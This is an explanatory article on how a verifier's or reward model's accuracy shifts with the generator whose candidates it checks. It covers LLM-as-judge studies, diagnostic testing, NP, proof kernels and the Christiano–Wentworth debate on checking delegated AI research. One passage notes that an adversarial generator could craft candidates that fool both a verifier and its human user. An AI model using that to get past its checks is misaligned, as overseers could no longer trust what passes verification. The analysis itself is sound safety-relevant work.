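# Why a verifier's accuracy depends on what generates the candidates

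## What a verifier's accuracy measures

A verifier is a program, model or person that judges whether a proposed answer is correct but does not itself define what is correct. Teachers marking exams and referees checking proofs are familiar examples. The generator is whatever produces the answers, and each answer to be checked is a candidate. Verifiers are now routine in artificial intelligence because a language model that fails on its first attempt at a problem will often succeed on its tenth or hundredth, which helps only if something can tell the good attempt from the bad ones. Developers also use verifiers to train models, by rewarding the outputs that a verifier accepts.

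A verifier's accuracy is an average over the candidates it judged. People tend to quote it as a single figure, but it can change when a different generator produces the candidates, even if the verifier stays the same.

Suppose an examiner without an answer key marks 100 answers to the same algebra question from each of two classes. In the first class, 60 answers are right and 40 are wrong, and she passes 57 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. In the second, weaker class, 20 are right and 80 are wrong, and she passes 19 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones.

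In AI, a model can act as the examiner. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 solutions per problem from each of 15 language models, using a collection that included 2,347 mathematics problems. Each of the 15 models then served as a verifier: it read a problem and a proposed solution, reasoned in writing and judged the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers counted the verifiers' mistakes using reference answers that the verifiers never saw. They define a generator as a distribution that assigns a probability to every possible response to a given problem, a definition that fits a class of pupils as well as a language model.

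### The measures and the precision formula

Several measures summarise such counts, and they answer different questions.

| Measure | Definition | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | correct candidates ÷ all candidates | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | accepted correct ÷ all correct | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| True negative rate (TNR) | rejected wrong ÷ all wrong | 0.80 | 0.80 |
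| False positive rate (FPR) | 1 − TNR | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Raw accuracy | right verdicts ÷ all verdicts | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR) ÷ 2 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Youden's J | TPR − FPR | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Precision | accepted correct ÷ all accepted | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Verifier gain | precision − p | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The examiner accepts correct scripts at the same rate in both classes, and incorrect scripts at the same rate too, so every measure built only from TPR and FPR is the same for both. Raw accuracy and precision differ because the classes have different shares of correct scripts. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the two measures carry the same information. A verifier that tosses a coin has a J of zero, and so does one that accepts everything.

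Precision is what matters to someone who will use the accepted answers, and it follows from the other quantities in two steps. Out of N candidates, pN are correct, and the verifier accepts a share TPR of them. The other (1 − p)N are wrong, and it accepts a share FPR of those. Dividing the correct acceptances by all acceptances, N cancels:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to an acceptance. The denominator, which may be called A, is the share of all candidates that the verifier accepts. Subtracting p from both sides and simplifying gives the verifier gain:

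gain = p·(1 − p)·J / A

So filtering helps when J is positive and hurts when J is negative. It cannot change the accuracy of a generator that is always right or always wrong. The formula also explains the last row of the table, where the examiner improves the weaker class's output more, although it is still worse than the stronger class's.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, proposed verifier gain because raw accuracy can mislead. A verifier that accepts everything has a raw accuracy of 0.9 on a generator with a base rate of 0.9, but a gain of zero. Gain estimates the improvement from resampling, which means drawing candidates from a fixed generator until the verifier accepts one. As the limit on draws rises, the chance that the accepted candidate is correct approaches the verifier's precision. Lu and colleagues tested resampling on 144 generator-verifier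 pairs with up to ten draws. The computed gain tracked the observed gain, more closely at ten draws than at three.

The result is exact for a single problem but may not hold for precision pooled over a dataset. Resampling returns one answer per problem, whereas pooled precision gives more weight to problems where the verifier accepts more often. Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time on one problem and 10% on another, and the verifier has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.5 on both. The pooled precision is 0.67, but resampling returns a correct answer 56% of the time. Zhou and colleagues avoid this discrepancy by computing precision for each problem and then averaging.

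### An average over the generator's candidates

Write a(x, y) for the chance that the verifier accepts candidate y on problem x. Then:

TPR = the mean of a(x, y) over the correct candidates that the generator produces

TNR = the mean of 1 − a(x, y) over the wrong candidates that the generator produces

The verifier determines only the function a, while the problems and the generator determine the weights in both means. Lu and colleagues write the rates as functions of the verifier, the generator and the dataset, but say that the rates describe "the verifier in isolation". Their notation is more accurate, because the rates also depend on the generator and the dataset.

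A simple checker makes the dependence plain. Suppose a program recomputes every line of arithmetic in a solution and accepts the solution if the lines hold. It catches every arithmetic slip. It catches no misread question, since a solution to the wrong question can have perfect arithmetic. Suppose also that it accepts every correct solution, so that its TPR is 1. If s is the share of a generator's wrong solutions that contain slips, and the rest come from misreadings, then

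TNR = s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0 = s

The same checker has a TNR of 0.9 when 90% of the generator's errors are slips and 0.1 when 10% are.

With a base rate of 0.5 for both generators, precision is 0.91 for the first and 0.53 for the second, so the gain over the base rate falls from 0.41 to 0.03. The second generator would need a base rate of 0.9 for its accepted answers to be as reliable as the first's, and the verifier would then reject only one candidate in a hundred. Zhou and colleagues measured shifts of this kind between real models, though real verifiers' blind spots are seldom so clear-cut.

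### Random and systematic errors

The checker's TNR collapsed and the examiner's rates held steady, although each faced two quite different generators, because they make different kinds of mistakes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in the setting of training on a verifier's verdicts. A random error depends on the problem and the output only through whether the output is correct, and is usually modeled as flipping the verdict with a fixed probability. A systematic error is a function of the problem and the output. The paper's examples are verifiers that wrongly accept answers close to the true one, or any output containing a particular keyword.

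If a verifier's errors are purely random, a(x, y) has one value for all correct candidates and another for all wrong ones. Its average within each group is then the same however the candidates are weighted, so TPR and TNR don't depend on the generator. Precision still does, because its formula includes p. In the example of the examiner's two classes, precision is 0.88 for one and 0.54 for the other. If the errors are systematic, a(x, y) differs among candidates that are equally correct or equally wrong, so a generator that produces more of the candidates on which the verifier fails will lower its rates. Changing the generator doesn't always have this effect, because the new one may spread its errors over the verifier's strong and weak spots in the same proportions as the old one.

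Under a strict reading of the definition, every mistake a deterministic program makes is systematic, because the same input always gets the same verdict. The mistakes can still behave like random ones if their triggers are unrelated to how the generators differ, but often they are related. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, mentions a checker that compares strings and so may reject "0.5" where the reference answer is "1/2". Its TPR depends on whether the generator prefers decimals or fractions. The survey also reports an audit of a mathematics checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. This flaw causes no errors until a generator begins to miss large numbers by one.

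The distinction matters to anyone who measures a verifier once and reuses the figures. The acceptance rate is A = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR, so someone who knows the two rates can recover an unknown base rate from the verdicts alone:

p = (A − FPR) / J

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when evaluators measure the rates on one model's answers and apply them to another's. This is sound if verdicts depend only on correctness. Otherwise, the error in the estimate grows in proportion to 1/J. For example, the arithmetic checker has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.1 on the first generator's solutions. It accepts 95% of the second generator's solutions when the true base rate is 0.5, so applying the first generator's rates gives an estimated base rate of 0.94.

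Fiedler also tested the assumption on questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions. On biology, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. The 95% interval for the gap was 0.19 to 0.51, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the gap uncertain. On mathematics, the same judge scored 0.64 and 0.67, with no detectable difference. Mistral Large, a judge from another family, also did much worse on Gemma's biology answers, which suggests the gap isn't just a Gemma judge favoring a Gemma model. The gap may instead arise because the two models get different questions wrong, and some of those questions are harder to judge. If verdicts depended only on correctness, there would be no such gap. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the reused rates ranked the less accurate model higher.

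### The spectrum effect in medicine

Medicine met this problem decades earlier, and calls TPR sensitivity and TNR specificity. Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted took both to depend on the disease and not on the population, an assumption that *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* traces and rejects. In 1978 David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein observed that the two rates could differ between groups of patients, for instance with the severity or location of the disease, as *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* recounts. A test that finds advanced disease easily may miss early disease, so a sensitivity measured on a hospital ward can be accurate for the ward but overstate the test's sensitivity in a screening programme. Specificity also varies, because people without the disease may have other conditions that trigger a positive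 result. Clinicians have long known that precision, which they call positive predictive value, changes with how common a disease is, but according to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* they often overlook changes in sensitivity. This variation between groups was originally called spectrum bias. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* argues for "effect" instead, because the variation is inherent in testing different groups and need not reflect a badly designed study.

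### Why a score has no fixed meaning

Many verifiers return a score instead of a verdict, and it is tempting to think that a score escapes the difficulty: a candidate that scores 0.9 should be a 0.9 candidate wherever it came from. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, give the relevant quantity a name. For a given problem, h(r) is the chance that a candidate scoring r is correct. (They call the cheap scorer a reward model and keep the word verifier for an exact final test, such as running a program against hidden test cases.) The generator, the scorer and the final test determine h jointly. If f₁(r) is the share of correct candidates that receive score r, and f₀(r) the share of wrong ones, then

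h(r) = p·f₁(r) / (p·f₁(r) + (1 − p)·f₀(r))

which is the precision formula again, applied to one score at a time. The base rate p comes from the generator. So do the weights behind f₁ and f₀, in the same way as for TPR and FPR. Let the arithmetic checker print 0.9 when it finds no slip and 0.1 when it finds one. At a base rate of 0.5, a solution scoring 0.9 is correct 91% of the time if the first generator wrote it, and 53% of the time if the second did.

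For some purposes this is harmless. Best-of-N selection draws N candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one, so only the order of the scores matters. The search method of Dughmi and colleagues doesn't need calibrated scores either. It runs exact tests on the highest-scoring candidates first, and requires only that h never fall as r rises. Under that condition, they prove that its expected cost is within a constant factor (154 in the proof) of the best possible for a searcher who knows h in advance. But whether h rises with r depends on both the generator and the scorer. Their scorer ranked correct candidates above wrong ones more often than chance on 70% of 27 contest mathematics problems. With a different generator and scorer, the share was 96% of 83 programming problems. A single cut-off score applied to candidates from two generators can also let through answers of very different reliability,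 even if the cut-off is sensible for either generator alone.

The dependence goes deeper when the candidate is unfinished. A process reward model scores a solution step by step, and users often read its score as the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found that such scores tend to be too high, and more so for weaker generators and harder, unfamiliar problems. They consider this unsurprising, because the chance of success depends on which model will carry on from the current step, and the scorer receives no information about that. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits the error accordingly. If q₁ is the true chance of success when the model that supplied the scorer's training data finishes the solution, and q₂ the chance when the model now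 in use finishes it, then

score − q₂ = (score − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

The first bracket is the scorer's own error, which better training can shrink. The second bracket does not depend on the scorer. For example, if one model completes a given half-solution correctly 80% of the time and another model does so 30% of the time, a score that is exactly right for the first model is 50 percentage points too high for the second model.

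## Difficulty as a property of the task

One view is that the task decides how hard verification is, and the generator affects only how many candidates are correct. Arithmetic, for example, is easier to mark than essays, no matter who takes the exam. The view is strongest where an exact check takes little compute. If a verifier can test every candidate against the definition of correctness, then a(x, y), the probability that it accepts candidate y on problem x, is 1 for every correct candidate and 0 for every wrong one. TPR and TNR are then both 1, and they stay at 1 with a new generator, because changing the generator only reweights the candidates.

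### Problems with cheap exact checks

Computer scientists study such problems under the name NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if there is a fast test R such that

the answer to x is yes if and only if some short y satisfies R(x, y)

"Fast" and "short" mean that the running time of R and the length of y grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. P is the class of questions that a program can answer fast without being given y. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, some questions have evidence that is easy to check but, in the worst case, infeasible to find.

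A solution can be much easier to check than to find. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid by looking for repeated digits in its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, but filling in the grid may take an hour of trial and error. The difference is far larger for factoring. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that difference.

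The definition of NP covers every possible y, so when the answer to x is no, no y passes R, however cleverly it was constructed. A mathematician and a language model may differ greatly in how often they find the right factors of a number, but multiplying the proposed factors will reveal every wrong answer.

### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, extends the idea to tasks with no formal definition. He compares the effort of checking a solution with the effort of producing one. Sudoku is far easier to check than to solve. Adding two 900-digit numbers is about equally hard either way, because checking the sum means doing it again. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and someone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but testing it takes years.

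Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is, in proportion, to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The check has low noise, meaning that its results correlate as tightly as possible with the quality of the solution.
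5. The check can rank solutions to the same problem by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one meets all five. Google's AlphaEvolve, which improves solutions by repeatedly guessing and checking, works on problems of this kind.

As evidence for the law, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that it would be hard for a benchmark to become popular without meeting the first four conditions. Popular benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about progress on hard-to-verify tasks, which we would need for comparison to test the law.

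The fourth condition also depends on the generator, because a correlation is always computed over some set of solutions. The program from the previous section catches every arithmetic slip and no misread question. On the same task, when half the solutions are correct, its verdicts have a correlation with correctness of 0.90 if 90% of the wrong solutions contain slips, and 0.23 if 10% do.

How hard a task is to verify also depends on what the verifier has available. Wei points out that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work beforehand. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem that would otherwise need an expert, and a good set of test cases saves a programmer from reading code line by line.

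### Christiano's case from practice and Wentworth's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues from experience that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every domain of research and development. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. Checking that general relativity explains the observations is far easier than inventing the theory. A buyer can test a quantum computer by running experiments on it, without knowing how to build one. Alignment researchers care about this because some of them hope to delegate their research to AI systems and check the results.

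John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the intuition comes from a selected sample of problems. People who hold it, he argues, are often thinking of P versus NP, but NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture therefore supports only the narrower claim that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy. We can't infer from it how many of the problems people care about are easy to verify.

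He then gives the opposite case, where checking is harder than generating. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since it can just print "hello". Deciding whether an arbitrary program halts is impossible in general. The standard proof, which goes back to Alan Turing, assumes that some program H can do it. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program halts when run on its own text, and does the opposite. When D is run on its own text, it halts exactly when H predicts that it won't, so H is wrong about D.

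A comment under the post gives an example that doesn't rely on impossibility. A semiprime is the product of two primes. Making one is easy, but when a 2,000-digit number has no small factors and is given without its primes, the only known general way to tell whether it is a semiprime is to factor it. This is the reverse of Cook's example. If the two primes are supplied with the number, a computer can quickly confirm that both are prime and that their product is the number. The same claim is therefore hard or easy to verify depending on whether the generator supplies the evidence, and developers can train generators to supply it.

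Another comment defends P versus NP on similar grounds. If the question stays fixed and the evidence can take any form, verifying can't be harder than generating, because a verifier can always ignore the evidence and use the generator's method. The argument doesn't apply to Wentworth's example, which changes the meaning of "generate" from finding a solution to a given problem to making up any object with a given property, which is usually easier.

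### Every candidate, or the candidates on offer

The main reply under Wentworth's post starts with everyday delegation, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and users can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. It then compares the halting example to a pile of sand. Anyone asked for a pile more than 6 inches tall can make one of 12 inches. Someone handed a pile of 6.0000001 inches would need very precise instruments and a definition of "tall" to judge it, but they can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, a customer who wants a program that halts, but receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, can send it back without working out whether it will ever find one.

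This judge gives up some true positives to avoid false ones, so it needs more draws. If a share p of a generator's candidates are correct, and a share c of those are clearly correct, a verifier that accepts only the clear cases needs 1/(p·c) draws on average. Even with this remedy, then, the number of draws depends on the generator. With p = 0.5, it is 2.5 when c is 0.8 and 200 when c is 0.01.

The two sides are measuring different things:

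worst-case error = the highest chance of a wrong verdict on any possible candidate

average error = the mean chance of a wrong verdict over the candidates that a given generator produces

Wentworth's halting example is about the worst case, while the reply is about the candidates that a person delegating work will actually receive. One commenter on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) argues that people control how they generate things but not how others do, so checking others' work can expose them to things they don't know how to handle.

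Average error depends on the generator, while worst-case error depends only on the task and the verifier. Worst-case error therefore fits the view that the task determines the difficulty, but it usually makes verification look hard unless candidates can be checked quickly and exactly. People who are optimistic about verification cite examples such as papers, software and quantum computers. These examples concern average error, and people who use them assume a particular kind of generator, usually a competent professional trying to do good work.

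The halting problem is undecidable, but a checker's accuracy on it still depends on which programs the generator produces. Suppose a checker runs each program for an hour and accepts those that have stopped. It never accepts a program that would run for ever, so its true negative rate (TNR) is 1. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the generator's halting programs that stop within the hour. For beginners' exercises that share may be close to 1, so undecidability would make little practical difference. For a generator whose programs stop only after a year, the share is 0.

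Asking for another candidate works only if the verifier can tell that a case is borderline. Wentworth answered that an adversary would look for candidates that fool both the verifier and the person relying on it. He added that reviewing papers seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. The other side replied that nobody could write papers either if a single error meant death, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a flaw. They also distinguished finding a flaw from confirming it. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, but laypeople can recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone points it out.

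Short evidence helps more with claims that something is wrong than with claims that nothing is. An attack that works is short evidence that a program has a security hole, but there is often no short evidence that a program has none. A third commenter doubted that fixing one reported problem after another would ever establish that a program has no holes. This difference comes from the task, which supports the view that the task matters a great deal.

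By 2024 Wentworth saw ease of verification as his main disagreement with Christiano. He wrote that most of the goods in his house were bad in ways he hadn't noticed but would have paid to fix. Several commenters said his post misdescribed Christiano's view. One objected that "verification is easier than generation" doesn't mean "verification is easy", so a keyboard's hidden flaws would count against the first claim only if building a better keyboard were easier than noticing them. In a reply under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth accepted that many desirable properties are easy to verify, but said that these rarely include everything that matters. A buyer can see at once that a chair and desk are usable, but may only later get a sore neck from the angle of the screen.

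That reply changes what the verifier must check. Checking whether a buyer can sit in a chair is a different task from checking whether it will hurt her after a month, and a verifier that does well on one may be useless for the other. Some choices have no agreed test. Another commenter observed that it makes little sense to ask whether choosing a fridge belongs to NP, because nobody can write down a procedure for deciding which fridge best serves a buyer's long-term values.

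### Sound checkers

A sound checker has no false positives even in the worst case. The standard example is the kernel of a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq. The kernel is a small program that checks whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. If the kernel has no bugs, it accepts no invalid proof, whoever wrote it. Human readers can accept an invalid proof. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours suffice for any map was accepted by mathematicians for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890.

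With a false positive rate of zero, the precision formula gives

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·0) = 1

for any generator that ever gets a proof accepted. A mathematician can then take proofs from a source that she doesn't trust. Aaronson, in *The NP genie*, imagines something similar for ordinary questions: a genie that can answer only by pointing to evidence that would convince any competent person who looked at it. Nobody needs to trust the genie, but it may fail to supply any evidence.

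How often a proof kernel accepts anything depends on the generator. If p is the probability that a generated proof is valid and TPR is the fraction of valid proofs the kernel accepts, the acceptance rate is p·TPR, and a user needs 1/(p·TPR) attempts on average. If the kernel accepts every valid proof, that means 10 attempts with a generator that is right one time in ten and 100,000 with one that is right once in 100,000. The kernel would reject everything from a brilliant mathematician who writes only in English. Repeated rejection is therefore weak evidence that a statement is false.

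The kernel also can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts lists and asks for a proof that its output is always in ascending order, but forgets to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list then satisfies her statement. If her candidates come from people trying to write sorting programs, nearly all those with valid proofs will sort correctly. If they come from a search for the shortest program with a valid proof, she will get the program that returns an empty list. The kernel checks the proofs correctly in both cases, but the share of accepted programs that do what she wanted falls from nearly 1 to 0.

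Writing a complete statement can take a lot of work. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post argues that expressing what a customer wants in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code, and that a security expert would still distrust the assumptions. Some other parts of formal verification may be getting easier. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) relays a prediction by Martin Kleppmann that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream programming, partly because language models make its notoriously difficult tools easier to use. A model can write a long proof that no person would have the patience to write. The checker will reject the proof if it is invalid, but it won't detect a requirement missing from the statement.

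### Learning to verify without learning to generate

If some tasks are easier to check than to solve, a model ought to be able to learn the checking alone. For one common type of verifier this was in doubt. A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and developers usually build it from a language model. An explicit reward model adds a small scoring layer on top of the language model's internal representation of the response. An implicit reward model instead computes the score from the probability of the response:

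r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π is the language model after training, π_ref is the same model before training, and β is a positive constant. Raising a response's score therefore raises the probability that the model will write it. Implicit reward models tend to rank responses less accurately than explicit ones. One intuitive explanation is that they must learn to produce correct answers as well as recognise them, which would put them at a disadvantage on tasks where producing a correct answer is harder than recognising one.

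Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that this explanation fails. Suppose every correct response must outscore every wrong one by δ. One way to achieve this is to multiply the probability that π_ref gives each correct response by e^(δ/β), then rescale all the probabilities so they sum to 1. Rescaling changes every score by the same amount, so the margin is exactly δ. The total probability of a correct response grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ/β is 2, a model that used to find a correct answer once in a billion attempts would now find one at most about 7.4 times in a billion, even though its scores separate correct from wrong answers perfectly.

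The theorem shows that such a verifier can exist, but not that training will produce it. Razin and colleagues therefore trained both types on the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is in NP and believed to be hard to solve. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Each prompt described a network with at least one such cycle, and each response listed the points in some order. The researchers started from Pythia-1B, a small language model, and trained it on pairs of responses in which only one was a Hamiltonian cycle.

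On new pairs, the implicit reward model scored the real cycle higher 99.3% of the time, against 98.0% for the explicit one. When asked to generate cycles, the implicit model produced no correct ones, even for networks it had seen in training. A model can evidently learn to verify without learning to generate. A later section discusses models that solve problems more accurately than they check solutions.

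The 99.3% is still an average over the wrong routes in the test pairs. The theorem's definition of a verifier covers every possible response, as the definition of NP does, but the experiment measured accuracy on a sample. A simple program that follows the route and checks each link would be right about every possible route.

A learned verifier's accuracy can fall sharply when only the wording of the candidates changes. In a further experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models, based on four language models, to prefer agreement. Both types were right every time on the original wording. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the explicit reward models still made no mistakes, but the accuracy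 of the implicit ones fell to about 2%.

Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models tended to score reworded disagreement above reworded agreement. The paper attributes this to the way they learn. Words that could fill the same place in a response share a fixed total probability, so training that makes "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely, which lowers the score of a response that means the same thing. Judging whether a response expresses agreement is about as easy as a verifier's task can be, and it was equally easy before and after the rewording. If a generator had happened to favour the new phrasing, the implicit verifier would have been wrong almost every time.

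Larger tests gave less extreme results. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on general chat, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on paraphrases and on French and Spanish translations. Both kinds of reward model lost accuracy, but the explicit ones usually did better. On mathematics and code, which differed from the training data in subject as well as wording, the implicit models did as well or better.

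## Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

Another view is that verification gets harder as the generator improves, because a strong generator's wrong answers can look correct, while a weak generator's often contain obvious mistakes. In the most direct test, which Zhou and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, each of 15 models checked solutions from all 15.

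The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. (The number before the B in a model's name gives its parameters in billions, a rough guide to its size.) Besides the 2,347 mathematics problems, the models answered 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language. The researchers measured a generator's strength by the share of its 64 attempts per problem that were correct, and a problem's difficulty by the average of that share over all 15 models. The verifiers marked eight of each generator's 64 attempts at a problem, four right and four wrong when there were enough of each.

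A strong model errs mostly on hard problems, while a weak one also errs on easy ones, so simply comparing TNRs across generators would mix the effect of the generator with the effect of the problems. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared TNRs only on problems that every generator had gotten wrong at least once. They sampled one wrong solution from each generator for each problem, repeated this eight times, and averaged the results. They compared TPRs the same way, on problems that every generator had solved at least once.

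TPR depended mainly on the problem, and TNR mainly on the generator. Verifiers accepted more of the correct solutions as problems got easier, but their TNR showed no clear trend with difficulty. As generators got stronger, the already high TPR rose slightly and TNR fell sharply. In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B had a TNR of 0.68 on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 0.17 on solutions by Qwen3-32B. A verifier with a TNR of 0.17 accepts 83% of wrong solutions, so filtering helps only if the verifier accepts more than 83% of correct ones. TNR fell with stronger generators in all three subject areas and for nearly every verifier.

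### Why verifiers reject correct answers to hard problems

Gupta and Joshi report that the verifier rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of the problems but only 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

Zhou and colleagues trace many of these rejections to verifiers that solve the problem themselves and get it wrong. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two balls that share a colour from the six in his bag, so the probability is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, found the right answer, but GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected it.

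To see how common this was, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's written reasoning on samples of 5,000 correct solutions at each level of difficulty. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. A verifier that rejects a correct answer will often have said something false along the way, so this percentage alone is weak evidence that these mistakes cause the rejections. The increase in such mistakes as problems got harder is stronger evidence. Most of the wrongful rejections on hard problems had some other cause, or one that GPT-4.1-mini missed.

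Suppose a verifier did nothing except solve the problem and accept any candidate with the same final answer. Then, on a given problem,

TPR = the chance that the verifier's own answer is correct

FPR = the chance that the verifier's own answer is the same wrong answer as the candidate's

Harder problems directly lower the TPR. They don't necessarily lower the TNR, because a verifier that fails to solve a problem will still reject most wrong answers if there are many ways to be wrong. This would explain why the TNR had no clear trend with difficulty.

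The same reasoning explains why balanced accuracy fell below 0.5, the score of a coin toss, on the hardest reasoning questions. If a question has three options and a verifier always picks one of the two wrong ones at random, it rejects every correct candidate and accepts a wrong candidate half the time, when the candidate matches its pick. Its TPR is 0, its TNR is 0.5 and its balanced accuracy is 0.25. With ten options, as in the knowledge questions, its TNR would be 8/9 and its balanced accuracy 0.44.

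### Mistakes that stay consistent

Another example shows that the verifiers did more than solve the problem and compare answers. Two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum of their numbers is even. The sum is even if both pick odd primes (25 chances in 36) or both pick 2 (1 in 36), so the probability is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added the probability of an odd sum and got 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the solution.

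GPT-4o made a different mistake on the same problem. It stated early on that both primes must be odd, which overlooks that two 2s also make an even sum, and reached 25/36 without another error. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the false statement in its review and accepted the answer. It had solved the problem when marking Llama's attempt, but this time it followed GPT-4o's argument.

Zhou and colleagues propose that this difference is general. Weak models contradict themselves or make basic arithmetic mistakes, which a reader can notice without knowing the answer. Strong models more often make one mistake near the start and reason coherently from it. To test this, they had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for three surface errors: self-contradiction, basic mistakes of calculation or fact, and a missing final answer. The stronger the generator, the less often its wrong solutions contained any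 of these errors.

This correlation fits the proposed mechanism, but the 15 generators also differ in many other ways. A stricter test would compare the verifier's TNR on wrong solutions with and without surface errors, all from a single generator. If surface errors make weak generators' mistakes easier to catch, most of the TNR gap between generators should also appear between these two groups within each generator.

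Some of the fall in TNR could also come from wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a strong generator's correct answer counts as an error, and a verifier that accepts it gets the blame. Weak generators would be affected less, because they seldom find the true answer. The researchers rechecked answers that their grading program had marked wrong, which catches unusual formatting but not a mistaken key. Still, wrong keys are unlikely to account for most of the fall. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B accepts 95% of correct solutions and would catch 68% of Qwen3-32B's real errors, the same share as for Llama. For its measured TNR to be 0.17, about 81% of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors would have to be correct answers:

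0.19 × 0.68 + 0.81 × 0.05 = 0.17

A more serious problem with the headline comparison is that it changes two things at once. Qwen3-32B is stronger than Llama-3.1-8B, but it also comes from the same model family as the verifier, Qwen. The verifier may have missed Qwen3-32B's errors because they were subtle, or because it tends to make the same ones. Verifiers from the other families also had lower TNRs on strong generators, so the shared family can't be the whole explanation, but it could have widened this gap.

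### Checking one's own work and a relative's

Lu and colleagues directly studied kinship between the model that writes a solution and the model that checks it, using 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. They treated a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length, as a separate family from its finished version. The nine benchmarks covered school and contest mathematics, Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, common sense, and questions in natural and social science. The main comparison used the 21 finished models and grouped the pairs by whether a model checked its own solutions, those of other models in its family, or those of models from other families.

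Verifier gain, the improvement from keeping only the solutions a verifier accepts, was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems were more accurate verifiers overall, but they accepted more of the wrong solutions from their own family, including their own, than weaker solvers did. They accepted slightly fewer of the wrong solutions from other families. Their gain from checking their own solutions was no larger than that of weaker solvers.

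Training for reasoning had a similar effect. It raised average solver accuracy by 35.4% for the Qwen3 models and 8.2% for the Qwen2.5 models. In both families, it also raised the FPR and lowered the gain when models checked their own solutions, but the gain from checking other families' solutions rose.

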